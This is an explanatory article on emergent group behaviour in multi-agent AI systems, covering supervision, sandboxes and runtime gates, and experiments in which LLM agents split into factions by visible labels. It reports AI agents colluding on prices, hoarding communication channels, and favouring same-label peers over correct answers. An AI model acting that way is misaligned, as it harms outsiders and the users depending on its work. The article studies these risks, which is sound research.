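# Emergent behaviour in AI systems without central control, and how rules and containment shape it

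## What do "unsupervised", "decentralised" and "emergent" mean for AI systems?

Emergent behaviour in AI systems is group behaviour that arises from the way AI agents affect one another and that nobody specified. Agents acting as competing sellers may settle on high prices. Agents that work side by side for long enough may develop shared conventions, split into camps, or divide up a job sensibly without being told how. Groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare when Hammond, Chan and colleagues surveyed their dangers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). By August 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described organisations as deploying agents rapidly, and added that an organisation with one agent faces little barrier to having many (*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026).

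Such patterns raise the practical questions of whether they tend to do harm and how far rules and containment can steer them. Both questions need some care with words, because "unsupervised", "decentralised" and "emergent" each have more than one meaning.

### Agents and multi-agent systems

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns its output into actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, the code that wraps around the model. This code writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, carries out any tool call in it (such as running a program or opening a web page), puts the result into the next prompt and repeats the process. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the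 company behind the Claude models, describes agents more briefly as LLMs "autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop matters because it lets an agent act, observe the effect and adjust, sometimes for weeks, which a chatbot that answers once and stops cannot do.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts several agents as a multi-agent system once they start to coordinate with each other or adapt to each other's behaviour. Two agents that share a computer but never touch each other's work are not a multi-agent system. Nobody has to design the system as a whole. An operator may tell agents to work together, or they may meet incidentally because different people gave them separate jobs in the same place. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept changing their prices in response to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. Hammond and colleagues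 call the incident harmless, and the bots were far cruder than an LLM agent, but they formed a multi-agent system that no one had designed.

### Who watches, and who directs

Supervision and centralisation are separate properties, though they are often confused. A group of agents is unsupervised if no human or monitoring program checks what the agents do and can stop it. This is unrelated to the machine-learning term "unsupervised learning", which means training on data without labels. A group is decentralised if no agent or operator tells all the others what to do. A group can therefore be supervised but decentralised, like swimmers watched by a lifeguard who doesn't tell them where to swim, or centralised but unsupervised, like a factory that follows a strict central plan at night with nobody in the building.

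Crossing the two gives four combinations, and all four exist.

| | One part of the system directs the rest | No agent directs the others |
|---|---|---|
| **People watch and can step in** | A research assistant: a lead agent sends out helpers while the company monitors | Agents with a common goal and a group chat, under their organisers' eyes |
| **Nobody checks each step** | Hundreds of coding agents working to tasks that planner agents set | Sixteen equal coding agents sharing one body of code |

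In Anthropic's research assistant, a lead agent analyses the user's question, creates subagents that search in parallel, and combines their findings. Anthropic monitors the agents' decision patterns and the structure of their interactions without reading individual conversations. This is much lighter supervision than having a person approve every action.

The agents with a group chat are part of the AI Village, a public project of the research initiative AI Digest. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the organisers gave different agents a shared goal, memory files, a virtual computer each, and ways to talk to one another. The organisers mostly don't intervene, but AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* lists some exceptions. The organisers may pause the Village to repair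 something, clear up a reasonable confusion about the set-up, or step in when the agents wander far from their goal, though they often let the agents wander to see what happens.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, describes an experiment that combined a hierarchy with little supervision. At Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, hundreds of agents worked at the same time on a single project and wrote over a million lines of code. According to Simon Willison's (2026) blog entry of the same title, planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. The judge's job is narrower than monitoring how the workers behave. Cursor's engineers followed the runs, so "unsupervised" here applies to the individual steps.

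In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes giving 16 copies of Claude the job of writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. No agent was in charge. Each copy picked a problem, usually the next obvious one, and claimed it by writing a small text file into a shared folder. It then did the work, merged in the others' changes, and deleted the file. No human stepped in while the agents worked, though Carlini wrote the tests the agents used to judge their progress, and rebuilt those tests when the agents got stuck.

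Both scales have degrees, and centralisation also depends on whether one operator can shut the whole system down. Each of these four groups had such an operator. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources classifies systems by who governs them. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. *Open environments* have no central authority. Carlini's team was decentralised in its daily work but belongs in the most centralised of these categories, while the two Amazon bots had no common owner. This difference matters when something goes wrong, because a single owner can stop all the agents even if it never gives them orders.

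### Rules, gates and sandboxes

A group that nobody watches or directs can still be limited in what it does. A stated rule is a prohibition or duty that agents receive in words and can break. A runtime gate is a check in the software around an agent that blocks an action unless a condition is met, whatever the agent says. A sandbox is an environment that limits what agents can reach, so that their actions have no effect outside it. But real sandboxes differ in permeability, which is how easily actions, money or information cross the boundary.

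The compiler project had all of them. Carlini's instructions told the agents to keep their progress notes up to date, but an agent could neglect to do so. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software that held the shared code forced the second one to pick another, and the agent could not have changed that by arguing. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated software environment, without internet access.

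### Emergent behaviour

Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviours as those that a complex entity made of interacting parts exhibits and that none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually. A traffic jam is an everyday example. Wilensky and Resnick (1999) describe students who were modelling a highway on a computer and saw a jam move backward along the road, although all the cars were going forward. The jam moved backward because cars kept leaving it at the front while others joined at the back, so the cars in it were always changing. If a road is full enough, a tiny variation in speed can grow into a jam even without an accident or a closed lane. This can happen although no driver wants a jam and nothing in how any driver behaves refers to one.

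Wilensky and Resnick attribute the students' puzzlement to a confusion of levels. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov apply the same idea to AI. They describe components that act on a micro-level and interact to produce macro-level behaviour, which cannot be deduced from the components individually.

A behaviour is not emergent just because many agents share it. If a thousand agents favour the same phrase because one company trained them all, each agent has the same habit. Researchers who study single models also use "emergent" in a different sense, for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Emergence does not require decentralisation. Anthropic's research system has a lead agent, yet small changes to that agent can unpredictably change how the subagents behave.

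The compiler project showed both designed and emergent behaviour. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to write documentation, so that part of the division of labour was designed. But when the agents turned to compiling Linux, every one of them hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. This was emergent because nobody had specified it and an agent working alone could not have done it.

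The practical test for emergence is to run the same agents alone and as a group, then compare the results. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) uses this design, running the same seven agents both as a group and one per run with no group context. An agent on its own has nobody to agree with, so an absence of agreement in the solo runs is almost guaranteed and proves little. The test is more informative for things a lone agent could do, such as making a detailed technical proposal or raising a price.

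*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a stricter definition of emergence. Riedl asks when a group of LLM agents is an integrated collective rather than a mere collection. Agents can act in step just because they react to the same signal, as strangers do when they open umbrellas in the rain. Riedl therefore looks for synergy, the information that sources provide only in combination. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and a prize depends on whether the coins match. Seeing one coin gives no information about the prize, but seeing both gives one full bit. Similarly, if the agents' joint behaviour helps predict what the group will do in ways that no single agent's behaviour can, the group has structure that its members lack.

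### Harm, and to whom

Emergent behaviour can be good or bad. Darius and colleagues point out that the behaviour of the parts, whether good or bad, does not always carry over to the whole. The whole therefore has to be judged by its own effects, which fall on different parties.

A group of agents can harm itself, in the sense that its members fail at their goals, for instance by using up a resource they all depend on. It can also harm the people the agents act for. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, a vague instruction about the semiconductor shortage led two subagents to duplicate each other's searches while a third looked into a different year's crisis, so the user got less research for the same effort. Third parties, who have no agent in the group and no say in it, can be harmed too. When sellers' agents drift into keeping prices high, the sellers gain and their customers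 pay more. A group can therefore do harm even when everyone who runs it considers it a success.

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds, according to what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

- **Miscoordination** is a failure to act together among agents whose goals are the same or compatible. Two self-driving cars both want to avoid a crash, but one follows a keep-left convention and the other keeps right.
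- **Conflict** occurs between agents with different goals, who harm one another or third parties in pursuing them. An AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, and other diners find nothing free.
- **Collusion** is cooperation that the agents' operators or the public do not want. Pricing algorithms at competing German petrol stations appear to have learned to keep prices up at drivers' expense.

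Their formal definition of conflict is broader than the everyday one. It covers any outcome, among agents whose interests partly overlap, where one agent could be better off without another being worse off. This includes both wars and overfished lakes.

The three categories also differ in how better models may affect them. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. The categories don't show how often groups of agents fail. The survey is meant to catalogue risks and, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, almost entirely leaves aside the benefits of multi-agent systems, so its long list of possible failures is not evidence that groups of agents usually fail.

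Differences other than goals can also divide a group. A faction is a subgroup whose members favour one another over the rest of the group, either in whom they contact or in whom they agree with. Factions can form even among agents that all have the same task. A fault line is an existing difference along which a group can split: which company's model an agent runs on, what label it carries, what goal it has, or how much money or computing power it can use. According to one argument about decentralised groups, structure forms along these fault lines once central control is gone.

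## Why would structure form along existing fault lines when central control is removed?

The argument that decentralised groups divide along their fault lines, and do harm as a result, has four premises:

1. A group to which nobody assigns a structure does not stay structureless.
2. The structure that fills the gap follows differences and ties that the members already have.
3. Feedback, such as imitation, loyalty and exclusion, hardens those differences into a split.
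4. The resulting structure serves subgroups at the expense of the whole group or of outsiders.

If all four hold, taking the centre out of a group of agents tends to do harm even when no agent starts out hostile.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction, and most of its parts come from work on people. A blog post, *When “Agentic” Goes Rogue* (2026), comes close to making it for AI. It objects to launching large numbers of loosely constrained agents in the hope that coordination will emerge, because swarms that coordinate implicitly are hard to govern and well suited to influence operations. But that claim is about steering a swarm, and it is weaker than the claim that the swarm will split in a predictable place.

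Findings about people may not carry over to software. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* treats the basic problems of organising as the same for any system with a goal, whatever its members are made of. As evidence, it shows that the failures in a catalogue drawn from 1,642 records of multi-agent runs sort almost perfectly into those problems. This supports asking the same questions about agents as about people, but the answers may differ, because an LLM agent usually has no friends from before the job and its operator can copy it or wipe its memory.

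### Groups don't stay structureless

In the early 1970s, many groups in the American women's liberation movement rejected leaders and formal procedures on principle. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued that "there is no such thing as a structureless group". When people meet for any length of time, their differences in talents, temperament and background soon affect who listens to whom. An informal structure therefore forms whether or not the group also chooses a formal one.

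In Freeman's account, the informal structure starts with members who are friends, so they talk between meetings and consult each other before decisions. If the group has set up no other channels of communication, these conversations are the only one. At meetings the friends repeat each other's points and give way to each other easily. The other members need the friends' goodwill to get anything done, but the friends can manage without theirs. Nobody has to plot for this to happen. A single circle of friends ends up running the group, while two or more circles may become factions competing for power.

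Freeman allowed that unstructured groups sometimes work well, almost always when the group has a narrow task, its members are few and alike, everyone communicates with everyone else, and more than one person can do each job. She put the limit at about five people, or up to 15 if the group consists of overlapping subgroups. Carlini's 16 copies of Claude, which built a compiler with no agent in charge, fit much of this description because they had one task and any copy could take over from any other. Their fairly orderly work is therefore consistent with Freeman's argument.

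The essay rests on one participant's observation of one movement. *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), a reply in the anarchist journal Black Rose, accepted that she wrote in good faith but called the essay destructive and distorted. The premise can also become true by definition. If any pattern counts as structure, every group has some, since even random contact leaves some members with more contacts than others. The premise is informative only if it means that influence or contact becomes more uneven than chance would make it.

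*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) offers some evidence of this kind for AI agents. It analyses metadata on 626 agents that use the Pilot Protocol, a network that gives agents addresses, encryption and a way to establish trust in one another. The protocol doesn't prescribe who should trust whom, but the agents formed one large connected web. The web has hubs, which are agents that unusually many others trust, and clusters of agents with similar capabilities. The paper calls such patterns "robust attractors" of autonomous agent populations, a strong conclusion to draw from a single network. Metadata can show who trusts whom, but not why, or whether being a hub gives an agent any power.

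### The structure follows differences that already exist

Old ties and access to resources decided who had influence in the groups that Freeman knew, though these groups believed they had no structure. Their informal elites chose members by background, personality and free time, not by competence or dedication to feminism. Early on, a woman usually had to be married to belong to an elite, and in many cities married to a man of the New Left, whose men had mailing lists and printing presses that the movement needed.

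The organisational researchers Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan made this idea more precise in 1998. In their definition, a faultline is strong when several of the members' attributes split the team into the same subgroups. The table shows two teams of four agents. In both, half the agents run on model X, half belong to owner P and half have a large budget.

| Agent | Team with a strong fault line | Team with crossed differences |
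|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model X, owner P, large budget | Model X, owner P, large budget |
| 2 | Model X, owner P, large budget | Model X, owner Q, small budget |
| 3 | Model Y, owner Q, small budget | Model Y, owner P, small budget |
| 4 | Model Y, owner Q, small budget | Model Y, owner Q, large budget |

In the first team, agents 1 and 2 share every attribute with each other and none with agents 3 and 4. In the second team, every pair shares exactly one attribute, so there is no obvious place to split. The two teams are equally diverse on each attribute and differ only in how the attributes line up.

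Lau and Murnighan suggested that strong faultlines threaten a team's cohesion and make consensus harder. In *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature*, Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues (2024) pooled 168 studies of 24,953 human teams. They distinguish dormant faultlines, where members' attributes would allow a split, from activated ones, where members experience the team as divided. Dormant faultlines were associated with more conflict but had no direct relation to performance or satisfaction, and harm to these depended on activation. Once Thatcher and colleagues controlled for activation, teams with dormant faultlines made better use of their members' information, perhaps because different people know different things.

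This supports a weaker version of the second premise. Existing differences mark where a group may split, but something else determines whether it does. Losing a central coordinator might activate a fault line, but the pooled result doesn't test that. It also doesn't show which differences matter to agents. Dormant fault lines were more likely to occur alongside activated ones when they were demographic, and agents have no age or sex. The agents on the Pilot Protocol clustered by capability, which is closer to the competence that Freeman's elites ignored.

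### Feedback can turn a mild preference into a sharp split

The economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) is the best-known demonstration that a small preference can produce a large division. His model uses two kinds of counters, which move when too few of their neighbours are of their own kind.

Six people labelled A and six labelled B sit in alternating seats around a circle. Each person looks at the two nearest people on each side and is content if at least two of those four share their letter. At the start everyone has exactly two, so everyone is content. Then the people in seats 6 and 7 trade places.

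From here on, a discontented person moves to the nearest gap where at least two of the four new neighbours match, and the others shift along to make room. If two gaps are equally near, the person goes right. Everyone who is discontented at the start of a round gets a turn, from left to right in the first round and from right to left in the second. People who have become content by their turn stay where they are, and anyone who becomes discontented during a round waits for the next one.

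| What happens | Seating (the last seat is next to the first) | Discontented people | Neighbours with the same letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sits in alternating seats | A B A B A B A B A B A B | 0 | 50% |
| Seats 6 and 7 trade places | A B A B A A B B A B A B | 4 | 42% |
| The B in seat 4 moves right, past two As | A B A A A B B B A B A B | 2 | 50% |
| The A in seat 9 moves right, past a B and an A | A B A A A B B B B A A B | 3 | 50% |
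| The B in seat 12 moves left, past two As | A B A A A B B B B B A A | 1 | 58% |
| The B in seat 2 moves right, past three As | A A A A B B B B B B A A | 0 | 75% |

After four moves the table has one block of As and one block of Bs. Nobody wanted this, and everybody had been content with the alternating seats. One move can prompt another, because each person who moves towards their own kind also takes a neighbour away from someone else. The B in seat 2, for example, was content until the B in seat 4 left, and had no B nearby once the B in seat 12 left too.

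In Schelling's own example, 70 people of two kinds stood in a line, and each wanted at least four of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind. At first, 26 were discontented. After two rounds of moves, everyone was content and the line had formed six solid clusters. By then 81.5% of neighbours were of the same kind, and 30 of the 70 people had no neighbour of the other kind.

How far groups separate depends heavily on the strength of the preference. On a checkerboard where counters moved to empty squares, requiring about a third of a counter's neighbours to be alike produced only slight separation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one. Requiring half produced more than four like neighbours for each unlike one. So a mild preference can be enough, but a very mild one may do little. In another run, the rule required three neighbours of the same kind and ignored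 the number of the other kind. The counters still ended up with just over 75% like neighbours, which suggests that loyalty can divide a group even without hostility.

It follows, as Schelling stressed, that an observer usually can't infer individual motives from the overall pattern. If agents divide into camps, this doesn't show that any of them dislikes the others.

Feedback can come from changes in opinion as well as from movement. *Why do faultlines matter?* (2007) describes a computer model of teams that combines four mechanisms: people influence each other, like those who resemble them (homophily), dislike those who don't (heterophobia), and reject the views of people they dislike. In this model, a strong faultline could harm a team even if opinions had nothing to do with demographic traits at the start. A chance difference between the average opinions of two subgroups can grow because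 each side moves towards its own members and away from the others.

These models show what can happen under their assumptions. Schelling assumed that everyone can see the difference between the groups, cares about it and can move freely. When he made the counters also prefer mixed company, more of them had to move, and they settled into more complicated patterns. He left out organised discrimination and economic inequality, which he thought might matter more in real cities. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, calls the model beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America arose. For AI agents, the equivalent of choosing a seat would be choosing whom to message, whose work to reuse or whose claims to believe. Experiments on factions among LLM agents can test whether agents have such preferences, and whether they are nearer a third or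 a half.

### Structure without a centre can be useful

The fourth premise introduces the claim of harm, and it doesn't follow from the other three. Freeman considered informal structures "merely inevitable", not inevitably bad, and thought they could be very useful. Her complaint was that informal elites are unaccountable, because a group that never gave its elite power has no way to take it back and so depends on the elite's goodwill.

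AI researchers have described harms that would fit the premise. In a multi-agent system mentioned in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026), the designers put too few constraints on how agents shared resources. The agents learned by trial and error to occupy the communication channels so that others couldn't get information. Nobody had programmed this, and it happened in repeated runs. But identical agents could hoard in the same way, so the case supports the fourth premise but not the second. Darius and colleagues point to the subtler danger that a small group of agents may control a much larger population through communication. For instance, techniques that merge local conventions into one common norm could give great influence to whichever agents can use them.

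By contrast, a long line of work studies order that nobody directs, often called spontaneous order. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. Much of the knowledge that matters is local and short-lived, such as the fact that a machine is idle or a ship is sailing half empty. A central board can't gather such facts in time, and if it reduces them to statistics, it loses the details that made them useful.

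His example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal, and the price rises. Manufacturers use less tin without knowing the cause, makers of substitutes sell more, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone ordering them to. Here the first premise is true, since a definite structure has formed without central control, and the fourth looks false.

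However, the tin example works because anyone who takes tin has to pay for it, so the price makes each buyer take account of other people's needs. When agents share something free, such as a communication channel, there is no price to discourage hoarding. And if sellers' agents collude, the price misleads everyone else.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the harder case, in which people share a resource without such a price. It is hard to keep people out of a commons, such as a fishery, forest or irrigation system, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others. The standard prediction was that users would ruin it unless a government or a private owner took control.

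Ostrom and her colleagues tested this in the laboratory with groups of eight people. Each person divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that the group could overuse. The group would earn most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource, while the game-theoretic prediction for self-interested players was 64. Players who couldn't communicate put in even more. When players could talk face to face, their earnings rose sharply, although nothing enforced their promises. Groups that could fine one another but not talk overused the resource less, but the high cost of the fines offset some of the gains. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90% of the possible earnings.

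The field evidence points the same way. In Nepal, irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves were generally in better repair than government-run ones, grew more rice and shared the water more evenly, and this held up in a database of 229 systems. Ostrom looked for particular rules that explained success and failure around the world, and found none. What the long-lived systems had in common was more general. In an updated list, her design principles are:

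1. Clear boundaries separate legitimate users from others, and the resource from its surroundings.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to what they gain.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Users, or monitors who answer to them, watch how much people take and what state the resource is in.
5. Sanctions are graduated: they start very low and rise if someone keeps breaking a rule.
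6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several nested layers.

A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds of them confirmed the pattern. This is strong evidence that a group can govern itself without someone in command, but successful commons still rely on rules. They have boundaries, monitors and punishments, and the seventh principle requires a government willing to leave the users alone. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expects something similar for agents in open environments, where any common governance is "polycentric" and comes from the voluntary adoption of shared standards. Ostrom also used "polycentric" for systems with many independent centres of decision.

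The first principle also does not refute part of the fourth premise, because a boundary keeps some people out. A price-fixing cartel can have a clear membership, careful monitoring and penalties that rise with each offence. By those measures it is well governed, and its customers suffer as a result. Ostrom's work is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that decentralised groups harm themselves than against the claim that they harm outsiders.

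Under this argument, structure leads to harm only if some members can shift burdens onto others who cannot see it, charge for it or punish it. Hayek's tin market and Ostrom's irrigation systems prevent this in different ways. Experiments with rules and institutions could test whether groups of agents can prevent it too.

### Central control can create fault lines too

The argument attributes this structure to the absence of central control, so it also depends on what central control would have done instead. Organisations can separate people as a matter of policy, which is one kind of segregation that Schelling set aside. Freeman warned that when a group adopts a formal structure, its old elite may use the rules to formalise its own position. She still thought this was an improvement in one respect, because members can openly challenge a formal position.

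A central controller may also pursue the wrong goal. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* describes an industrial platform that connected several factories and optimised the efficiency of each one separately. The factories became busier, but deliveries took longer overall, and the bottleneck moved from one factory to another. The platform had built the existing division between the factories into how the whole system worked.

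Central control also creates a risk that everything fails at once. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024) describes a system in which a single model issues step-by-step commands to all the other agents. If that model makes a mistake or stops working, it can affect every agent. Some designs for large virtual worlds instead divide the world into regions, each with its own authority. This keeps failures more local but, according to the survey, makes it harder to keep the whole world consistent. Which kind of failure is worse depends on the task and on how good the central controller was.

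### What AI agents would have to do to support the argument

Researchers can test each premise's predictions more cleanly on agents than on people, because they can rerun the same group of agents and change only one thing.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure appears | Agents without roles come to differ in influence or contact by more than chance, and the differences last | Contact stays as even as random choice would make it, or patterns keep dissolving |
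| 2. It follows existing differences | Camps match model family, label, owner or resources, and change when experimenters reassign the labels at random | Camps cut across these differences, or form just as readily among identical agents |
| 3. Feedback hardens it | Agents favour their own side more as time goes on, and less so if they can't see which side others belong to | A first leaning stays the same size or fades |
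| 4. It does harm | The group or outsiders end up worse off than when the same agents have a coordinator | The group does as well or better, at no cost to outsiders |

Reassigning labels at random matters for the second premise because real differences between agents tend to occur together. Two agents that run on the same model may agree because they had the same training, even if neither responds to what the other is. If a meaningless label changes whom they agree with, shared training can't explain the change.

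A group of agents that splits into camps without central control might also have split under a coordinator. To show that the lack of central control caused the split, researchers have to run the same agents on the same task with and without a coordinator, and measure the effects on outsiders as well as on the group.

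## Do AI agents form factions when nobody assigns sides?

Groups of AI agents can split into camps without being told to, but in the most direct experiment they did so only when they could see a label on each agent. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put models from several developers into one group and varied only what the agents knew about each other. Some runs used false labels to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the model behind it, which a test of the fault-line argument requires.

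### Two games with nothing to gain from taking sides

The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five open-weight model families, whose weights anyone can download. The families were Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM. No agent had authority over the others. In each round, every agent voted, then sent its vote and a short message to two agents of its choice.

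In Leader Election, the group had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, the agents voted on whom to remove. Each removal required about two-thirds of the votes, and the group won if it shrank to a set size within 20 rounds (30 for the largest groups). All the agents won or lost together, so an agent earned nothing by supporting its own family, becoming leader or surviving.

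In the unlabelled condition, agents saw each other only as "agent_0", "agent_1" and so on. In the labelled condition, the prompt added everyone's model family, as in "agent_0 (Qwen)". In the mislabelled condition, the researchers shuffled the families so that every agent had a false one, both in its own prompt and in its peers' prompts. They repeated the labelled and mislabelled conditions with colours such as teal and coral in place of the family names. They ran each configuration 50 times.

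### Measuring a faction

Del Giudice and colleagues count agents as factions only if they agree more with agents who share their label than with those who don't, and if the camps visible in the voting match the labels. Agents can vote for the same candidate without meeting these conditions.

The analysis starts with an agreement graph, a map of which agents follow which. The arrow from agent A to agent B has a weight between 0 and 1, which is the share of A's messages after which B votes in the next round as A had just voted.

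Suppose agents 1 and 2 are labelled teal, agents 3 and 4 are labelled coral, and each agent sends two messages a round for four rounds.

| Sender and recipient | Same label? | Messages | Times the recipient followed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Yes | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 1 | Yes | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 to 4 | Yes | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 3 | Yes | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 3 | No | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
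| 1 to 4 | No | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 to 4 | No | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 1 | No | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 2 | No | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 to 3, 3 to 2, 4 to 1 | No | 0 | – | 0 each |

The four same-label weights average 0.75 and the eight cross-label weights average 0.25, so the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. Pairs that never talk count as zero, so the ratio reflects whom agents contact as well as whom they follow.

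Next, an algorithm without access to the labels groups agents that often follow one another into communities. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how well these communities match the labels. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance-level match. Here the algorithm would put agents 1 and 2 in one community and agents 3 and 4 in the other, so the AMI would be 1. If it had paired 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, the AMI would be −0.5, which is worse than chance because a random pairing would match the labels one time in three.

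Del Giudice and colleagues called a configuration factional only if it passed two statistical tests on the ratio and two on the AMI.

### The groups split along the labels they could see

All 24 labelled or mislabelled experiments produced factions, and none of the 12 unlabelled ones did. The table gives the range of average AMI scores across group sizes.

| What the agents saw | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
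|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

The most informative runs are the mislabelled ones, where the camps followed the labels. A Qwen model whose prompt called it a Gemma, for example, would side with the other agents labelled Gemma, whatever models they really were, rather than with the other Qwens. This suggests that the agents were responding to the label, not siding with each other because similar models reason or write alike.

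True families met the criterion in only two of the 12 mislabelled experiments, both with nine agents split 4-3-2. With that split, the researchers couldn't give every agent a false label without giving one whole family the same label, so the true and false groupings overlapped. The results with colours show that the reputation of a name like "Gemma" isn't necessary either. When asked which family they belonged to, mislabelled models gave the false label 78% of the time and the true one 11% of the time.

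The underlying model may still contribute to a split once a label has started it. In Leader Election, AMI was higher with true names than with shuffled names at every group size. But agents that shared a model did not form a faction without a visible label.

Splitting hurt performance. On average, labelled groups took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens (the pieces of text that models produce), and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The drop in success varied a lot. In Leader Election with nine agents, success fell only from 100% to 96%, while in Exclusion with 12 agents it fell from 82.5% to 50%. The averages for rounds and success leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was nearly impossible with or without labels. Unlabelled groups won 8 of 100 games and labelled groups won none.

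The researchers also had groups elect a leader whose answer to a hard science question would count as the group's. In groups of nine agents, labels lowered the share of correct answers from 82% to 75%. In one game, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, saying that Qwen models are usually reliable. A round later, after two Qwen agents had given it the wrong answer, it switched to that answer. The group elected the agent it had voted for and got the question wrong.

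Agents can form factions like these without any liking for their own side. When any leader will do, an agent still needs some reason to pick one, and a shared label gives agents an obvious choice to coordinate on. With three families, though, the group has three such choices. The agents may also have thought the choice mattered, since the prompt described the leader as the group's only channel to humans.

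The unlabelled groups also had no coordinator, yet they didn't split by model family, and in Leader Election they almost always reached a decision. Removing central control is therefore not enough to produce factions along model lines. Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test labelled groups with a coordinator, so it is unknown whether one would have kept them from splitting.

### A label matters less when favouritism has a price

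In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed that sorting people into arbitrary groups was enough to make them give more to their own group. In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) adapted this "minimal group" design to AI agents that interact for a long time.

Ten agents carried the invented label Kappa and ten carried the invented label Tilon. On each of 500 turns, the simulation paired an agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment, criticise, cooperate with or gossip to the partner, offer an alliance, or stay neutral. Trust ran from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and changed by fixed amounts after each action. Lee tested six models, with 20 runs per model in each condition.

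Agents trusted both groups about equally when group labels were hidden. When the labels were visible, agents from all six models treated their own group better, and their trust in it ended up 0.014 to 0.100 higher than their trust in the other group. In one pair of consecutive turns, a Kappa agent greeted a Tilon agent neutrally and complimented another Kappa agent, although it trusted both equally. Limiting how often agents could cooperate did not increase the bias in any model.

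When the agents could see labels, they directed more of their compliments and cooperation to their own side, but they didn't criticise or gossip more. An auditor who counts types of action could therefore easily miss the bias. The final trust gaps depend partly on Lee's rules for updating trust, so they don't predict the size of the effect in real systems. The largest model also had only 12 billion parameters.

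Agents give up nothing when they compliment each other, however. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested what happens when being generous means keeping fewer points. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups divided points for ten rounds, and then each made a series of one-off decisions. In one version, an agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep none. The group label had a large effect in 12 of 15 OpenAI models, with a median of about six points. When agents could keep points for themselves, the median fell to about two.

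Under this stake, what the agents had seen mattered more than the label. On 11 of the 15 models, a history of play added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, which extended to strangers who shared only the agent's group label. Chen then scripted the histories. Agents that had watched everyone share equally showed little or no favouritism. Agents that had watched their own group favour the other side did the same, on all 15 models. When one member of the agent's group had been stingy and one outsider generous, the 11 stronger models preferred the outsider, while the four smallest preferred their own group.

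When agents copy earlier moves, a small difference can turn into a split, but copying can also keep a group fair. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra divided points evenly in nearly every live game because its first moves were even and its later moves copied them. After a scripted history of mutual favouritism, it favoured its own side by 5.6 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was less affected by the same script, favouring its own side by only 0.8 points.

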